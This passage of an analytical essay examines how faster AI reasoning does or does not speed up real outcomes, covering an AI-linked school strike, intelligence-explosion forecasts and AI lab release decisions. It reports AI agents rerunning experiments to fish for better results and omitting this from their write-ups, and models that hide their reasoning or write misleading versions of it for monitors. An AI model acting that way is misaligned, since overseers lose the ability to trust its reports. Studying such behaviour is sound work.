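A thousand targets in a day is a throughput of one every 86 seconds. Work on any one target, including the school, may have taken longer, because militaries usually prepare targets for the opening of a war well beforehand and many people can review them at the same time. No public record shows how long people spent thinking about the school as a target or checking it, so nobody outside the investigation can calculate a pass-through.

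Bloomberg's account of the failure is the most detailed. According to the summary in Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, officials involved in the review blamed outdated intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes. Erfan's headline goes further than the evidence, because officials were describing an internal review to reporters, not a published Pentagon finding, and they named AI as one of several causes.

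Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. That can be reconciled with the press reports, because a program can work as designed and still recommend a school as a target if its data wrongly describe the building as a military site. The officials reportedly complained mainly that people relied on the recommendation without checking that the data were current.

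The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor refuted this account in public. Its investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, but the military delayed a related intelligence review, according to a CNN report described in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress called for the results on 13 July, as Stewart and Ali report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). Petraeus had no known part in the strike, and his remark in October stated only what he believed. Even if he is right, a human decision is not necessarily a check, and Romanchuk and Bondar give a similar warning about approvals in software teams.

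A better check may not have needed much time. If an analyst spent ten minutes comparing each of 1,000 targets with a recent satellite image, the work would take 167 hours, or one day for 21 people on eight-hour shifts. Some buildings would need much longer, and a recent image might not exist for all of them. Still, speed alone doesn't seem to have made checking impossible. If Bloomberg's sources are right about the staff cuts, the military had fewer people to catch errors just as the number of targets rose.

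Increasing the number of strikes is dangerous even when each target is checked as well as before. Suppose one strike in 1,000 hits a school, hospital or similar building by mistake. A military that strikes 50 targets a day would make such a mistake about once every 20 days, and could change its procedures before the next one. At 1,000 strikes a day, it would average one such mistake a day, perhaps before anybody had found out about the previous one.

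Old information has caused similar disasters without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency. The databases that should have caught the mistake still listed the embassy's former location, and several reviews missed it. So the school strike might have happened with human analysts alone. The published reports don't show whether Maven made the error more likely or only passed it on faster.

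### Comparing the four

| Case | Total time | Time on thinking | What set the pace | The check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 342 days | 2 days, after years of preparation | Infections and safety follow-up | Regulators kept it |
| Riemann hypothesis | About 46 days | About 41 days | Finding the argument | Programs did most of it |
| Missile crisis | 12 days | About 4 days before the main choice | Persuasion, messages and the Soviet reply | Advisers used the time to change course |
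| School strike | Not public | Not public | Not public | Press reports say it failed |

The two quickest steps, designing the vaccine and certifying the proof, both relied on earlier work. Researchers already knew how to stabilise the spike protein, and mathematicians had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis. This preparation helped because neither the method nor the statement had changed by the time people needed it. But a building's use can change in a month, and if the reports about Minab are right, the military also relied on earlier work that was out of date.

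The cases also differ in how far a mistake can be undone. A proof can be withdrawn if someone finds a gap, as happened with three of OpenAI's October papers, none of which had Lean code. A regulator can suspend a vaccine, but only after some people have received it. Nobody can reverse a missile strike, so the case for keeping a slow check is much stronger there than in mathematics.

These cases are a poor sample because they are famous, three of them for ending well. Long deliberation has also preceded bad decisions, so the missile crisis alone is weak evidence that more deliberation leads to safer ones. The American government spent about a year preparing the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, which failed within three days in April 1961, under the same president as the missile crisis and with several of the same advisers. In 1914 the governments of Europe had a month between the assassination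 in Sarajevo and the first declaration of war, and they still went to war.

The timelines can show where time went, but they also can't show what would have happened if it had been spent differently. There was no second 1962 in which Kennedy had one day, and no second Minab in which analysts chose targets without Maven. The vaccine comes closest to a fair comparison, because several companies raced to solve the same problem and regulators judged their candidates by similar trials. A comparable test for Maven would need a sample of targets from before and after the military adopted the system, including those that analysts rejected. The rejected targets would show how often the check worked, but they are the least likely to appear in the news.

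## Forecasts of AI progress that rest on the answer

Some researchers expect AI to speed up its own development. If AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, each improved system can help design the next. An "intelligence explosion" would follow if this loop compressed years of progress into months or less. How likely that is depends largely on how much research speeds up when thinking does, because researchers also have to wait for experiments, combine their results and check them.

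### From more researchers to faster progress

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual argument. Better software lets the same computers run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which then improve the software further. But ideas get harder to find as a field advances, which works against this feedback loop.

Forecasters compare the two forces using *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If *r* is 1.5, doubling the effort makes software 2.8 times as efficient, which is more than enough to supply the next doubling of effort, so progress accelerates. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

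Chan and colleagues cite estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

A single training run for a leading model can take three months or more. Suppose a new generation of models takes a year, with nine months of research followed by three of training. Instant research would shorten the cycle to three months, so progress could be at most four times faster. Companies may be able to get around this limit by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training, or by reaching a given ability with less training. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence on how much slow processes like training runs would limit progress.

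The evidence on how much computing power limits AI progress is mixed. If useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't cause an intelligence explosion. But if small experiments reliably predict what will work at full scale, researchers can test many more ideas on the same machines.

### Why a million researchers may not be enough

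Economists' standard models assume that each extra researcher adds less than the last, but that enough researchers could still make progress arbitrarily fast. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) finds the second assumption implausible. A firm can double its output by duplicating everything in its factory, but two research teams that write the same paper have produced only one useful paper. Extra researchers therefore speed up progress only to the extent that they can divide the work into different tasks, do those tasks at the same time and combine the results.

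Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. He calls such tools "parallelization technology" and counts Anthropic's agent teams as an example. At any moment, useful research effort is then the smaller of the effort available and the effort that current tools can put to work at once.

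What happens after AI takes over research depends on how fast those tools improve:

| Parallelization technology improves | Result |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort grows | The conventional forecast still holds |
| Faster than technology in general, but slower than research effort | An explosion still happens, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Growth may be faster, but doesn't keep accelerating |

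Trammell describes two limits on AI research. Many experiments are serial, like a hard Sudoku puzzle, so a faster chip could shorten them but extra computers can't. Researchers also have to coordinate, because a million of them are useful only if they choose different plans, learn from each other's results and fit their work together.

Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together, because copies of an AI system can share what they know quickly. The judgement of AI systems doing research about what to study may also improve faster than a person's, and these systems presumably won't leave to start a competitor. Their main weakness today is that they think alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than an Einstein and a Bohr, although developers should eventually be able to build more varied teams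 of AI systems.

He still thinks automated research will probably bring a technological explosion, but he complains that nobody has measured one of the numbers that determine its timing. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. Fixing the period helps separate the effects of crowding from those of running out of easy ideas. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much those tools raise the useful number of agents.

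Existing experiments come close. In *AgentRxiv* (2025), three automated laboratories working in parallel reached their accuracy milestones sooner than one alone, at about three times the cost and with some duplicated work. *GitSwarm* (2026) let agents build on one another's experiments, but cautions that progress alone doesn't show how much the sharing contributed. The agent-team tests described earlier mostly used fewer than ten agents, far short of a million.

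### One forecast with only the bottleneck changed

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Their forecast uses a common equation from growth economics:

Growth rate of technology = α × *S*^λ × *A*^(−β)

*S* is the number of researchers, with each AI system counted as the number of people it could replace. *A* is the level of technology, and α is a constant. MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ at 0.75, so doubling the number of researchers makes progress 1.7 times faster. This is a pass-through of 0.75 from research effort to progress, in the terms used for decisions. They set β at 2.4, so each doubling of technology makes the next percentage point of growth about five times as hard.

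In their conservative scenario, research effort grows fivefold every year for ten years after AI matches the world's human researchers. They calculate that technology would end the decade at about 50 times its starting level, equivalent to more than 300 years of ordinary progress.

Trammell's limit caps *S* at the number of researchers who can usefully work at once. The table changes only this limit. It assumes technology starts out growing at 1.25% a year, the steady rate the equation gives when the number of researchers grows by about 4% a year.

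| Yearly growth of the limit | Years of progress in a decade, if the limit applies from the start | Years of progress, if the limit starts 100 times higher |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 279 | 279 |
| 3 times | 164 | 274 |
| 2 times | 81 | 192 |
| 1.5 times | 36 | 136 |
| 4% | 10 | 77 |

(The top row is slightly below MacAskill and Moorhouse's own result, probably because they started from a different growth rate.)

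In every row, AI supplies ten million times as much research effort by the end of the decade. If the limit applies from the start and grows by only 4% a year, nearly all of that effort is wasted and the decade brings just ten years' worth of progress. Chen and Stratton's projections for software firms were similarly sensitive to how fast review improves.

The last column supports the optimists. If the one-time jump that Trammell expects lets 100 times as many researchers work together, a limit that then grows by half each year still allows more than a century of progress in the decade. A sceptic who rejects the compressed century on these grounds has to believe that the limit is both close and slow to rise, and nobody has good measurements of either.

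The equation leaves out physical experiments, which may matter more. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for them by roughly guessing that a century of progress in a decade would take ten times the research effort the equation implies.

### How takeoff models treat speed, copies and experiments

A takeoff model forecasts how quickly AI would improve once it can do most AI research. One of the best known, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), adds up the coding done by people and AI systems, then takes the square root to allow for the difficulty of working in parallel. A hundred times as much coding labour therefore counts the same as making coders ten times faster.

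The model then combines coding with the computing power available for experiments. It measures experiments by the computing power they use, not by how long they take, so it does not directly represent a training run that must last three months. It also includes "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments, which lets better AI make more progress with the same number of experiments.

The default settings make coding and computing power fairly good substitutes, with an elasticity of about 0.87. If the two start out equally important and computing power stays fixed, making coding ten times faster produces 2.9 times as much experimental work, and unlimited coding produces 87 times as much. With Demirer and colleagues' estimate of 0.25 for software, both figures fall to about 1.26. That estimate concerns different inputs and may be wrong for AI research, but changing this one disputed number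 is enough to change the forecast from an explosion to a small improvement.

The four main parameters in Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) are the initial speed-up from automating AI research, the returns to research effort, the distance to the ultimate limits of software, and the diminishing returns to parallel labour. They don't include the length of an experiment.

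Forecasts have moved by years as these assumptions changed. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the project's previous model, largely because it assumed smaller speed-ups before that point. In August 2026, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) started to base the forecast on how much AI was already speeding up software engineers, a measure they preferred to the length of task that AI can complete.

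By November the predicted dates had moved much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development much. The term means roughly an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without any AI. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress among them, had given even odds of reaching that point before 2029. They changed their minds mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past.

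### What AI laboratories have achieved so far

METR estimated Anthropic's speed-up at 1.3 to 3 times and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of it. Lifland and colleagues therefore estimated that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times faster.

In a separate calculation, METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* estimates that a researcher who produces eight times as much code becomes about 2.8 times as productive, a pass-through of 0.5. The estimate hardly depends on how well code can substitute for other work, because two effects nearly cancel. If code substitutes poorly, researchers will have moved some of their time away from coding, so each hour of coding must have sped up by more than eight times, but the additional code is also worth less.

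If the eightfold figure also applied to Anthropic, the pass-through from code to overall progress would be about 0.26, close to the figure for software releases on GitHub. Both estimates are too rough for the match to mean much.

Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. If that 26% took no time and nothing else changed, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times faster. AI also assists with much of the rest, which may explain why METR's estimate is higher.

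Inventing a new research method by itself is a harder test for AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an evaluation in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to find a better way to improve a language model after its main training. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent human-invented method that neither model had seen.

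Fable 5's method produced no improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared the methods over similar training times and excluded gains that broke the spirit of the task, that figure fell to 15%.

Both models had also rerun nearly identical experiments, which makes a good score by luck more likely. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up barely mentioned them, and Sol's left them out. Epoch's researchers had to check every result themselves. A laboratory that relied on such agents would get more results per week, but its reviewers would have to treat each one with suspicion.

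Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human method during training but still didn't fully match it, which suggests that having the idea isn't the only difficulty. However, the evaluation covers a single problem, and newer models have come out since. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither model met Epoch's standard for an employee on Epoch's own work tasks. The same month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

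In the same autumn, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, and a program could check every step of the proof. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended ones. They also report that expert reviewers rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. The loop could speed up soon if AI research is mostly like writing code that has to pass a test, but people will limit its pace for longer if it depends more on judging which results to believe.

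### A century of technology with today's institutions

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine everything discovered between 1925 and 2025 arriving within ten years. On that timeline, the first atomic bomb test would come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours.

They point out that if people and governments sped up as much as technology, history would simply run faster. But people would still think, learn and negotiate at their old speed. Compared with the technology around them, it would be as if they were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

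Institutions have fixed schedules too. The FDA must announce meetings of its outside advisers at least 15 days beforehand. The meeting on Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine came almost a month after the trial results, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest the notice rule may have been one reason. If technology advanced ten times faster, as much would change during a 15-day notice period as now changes in 150 days.

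MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that a sufficiently capable AI could deal with some of these problems when they arise, but some decisions will come before such AI exists. A group might use moderately advanced AI to seize power, and would then control the more advanced AI that could have stopped it. Treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate, and politicians serve fixed terms. Some bargains are also possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed fifth of the benefits to a one-in-five chance of all of them, but once one side has won, it has little reason to share.

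The argument about slow negotiations is the weakest of these, because MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect AI to make agreements easier. They imagine AI delegates that exchange secret information, report only the final deal and forget everything else. Trustworthy delegates could remove the need for the long silences in the bargaining models. But both sides would first have to agree to trust them, which might take years.

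The forecast is also in tension with itself, because if institutions keep their old pace, they will delay many of the new technologies along with the decisions about them. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that total progress is an average across fields. Mathematics and computer science could advance quickly even if medicine made no progress, and slower fields could run better-designed experiments or replace some of them with simulations. That answer is reasonable if progress means discoveries, but less so if it means treatments reaching patients, who would still have to wait for drugs to complete trials.

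In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that economists should study the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a little more intelligence helps when other factors also limit progress. He thought factors such as slow experiments, missing data, laws and people's habits would limit AI heavily at first, but that AI would increasingly find ways around them. He guessed that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years, about a tenfold speed-up.

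Kapoor and colleagues cite Amodei's compressed-century prediction as an example of a view that often ignores bottlenecks. This is a little unfair to Amodei, who spent much of his essay on them. The two sides disagree mainly about how easily AI can get around bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues expect the pace of AI's effects on society to depend more on human and organisational change than on further gains in AI's abilities.

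Kapoor and colleagues don't treat today's delays as permanent, though. They would ask which parts of a clinical trial protect patients, whether computer simulations could replace some testing, and how regulators might work differently, whereas people often end the discussion at the fact that trials take years. Their approach seems the most useful one for any of the bottlenecks in these forecasts, since a trial that must wait for infections to occur needs a different remedy from one held up by a missing signature.

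### Deciding whether to release a model

AI companies face the same problem when they decide whether to release their own models. On 10 August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused parts of its work on a new model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) explained that the company couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level in its safety framework.

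On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. It would release the model anyway but at first limit the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI released Astra two days later, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), 24 days after the pause was reported.

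The check produced a worrying result, so OpenAI split the decision, much as the power company in Siddiqui's example built one plant and waited to choose the second. OpenAI was also rewriting the safety framework during those weeks. That may have been sensible, since most of the old text dated from 2023, but it makes it hard to tell how long approval would have taken under a fixed standard.

Governments can also cause delays. In June the White House asked OpenAI to postpone the broad release of GPT-5.6, after a similar directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to two models, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

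The next decisions may take longer. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said the companies had unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones and had struggled to make these models safe enough to release. Some thought the problem could be solved, and others wanted to stop training new models. The sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't judge how representative they are, but neither company's reply disputed that safety could slow releases.

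More capable models can be harder to check. Mills's sources said the most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Suppose a company used to spend six months developing a model and two months checking it. If AI halves the development time but the new model needs 8 months of checking, the total rises from 8 months to 11, a pass-through of −0.46.

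A delayed release doesn't necessarily slow the research loop, because a company can use a model internally without selling it. Anthropic's staff heavily used an unreleased "Model 2" for coding and other work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company described the model as one of many exploratory versions that it never intended to release. A check slows the loop only if it comes before the company uses a model internally or trains its successor. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the start of training for one recent model to allow for more security.
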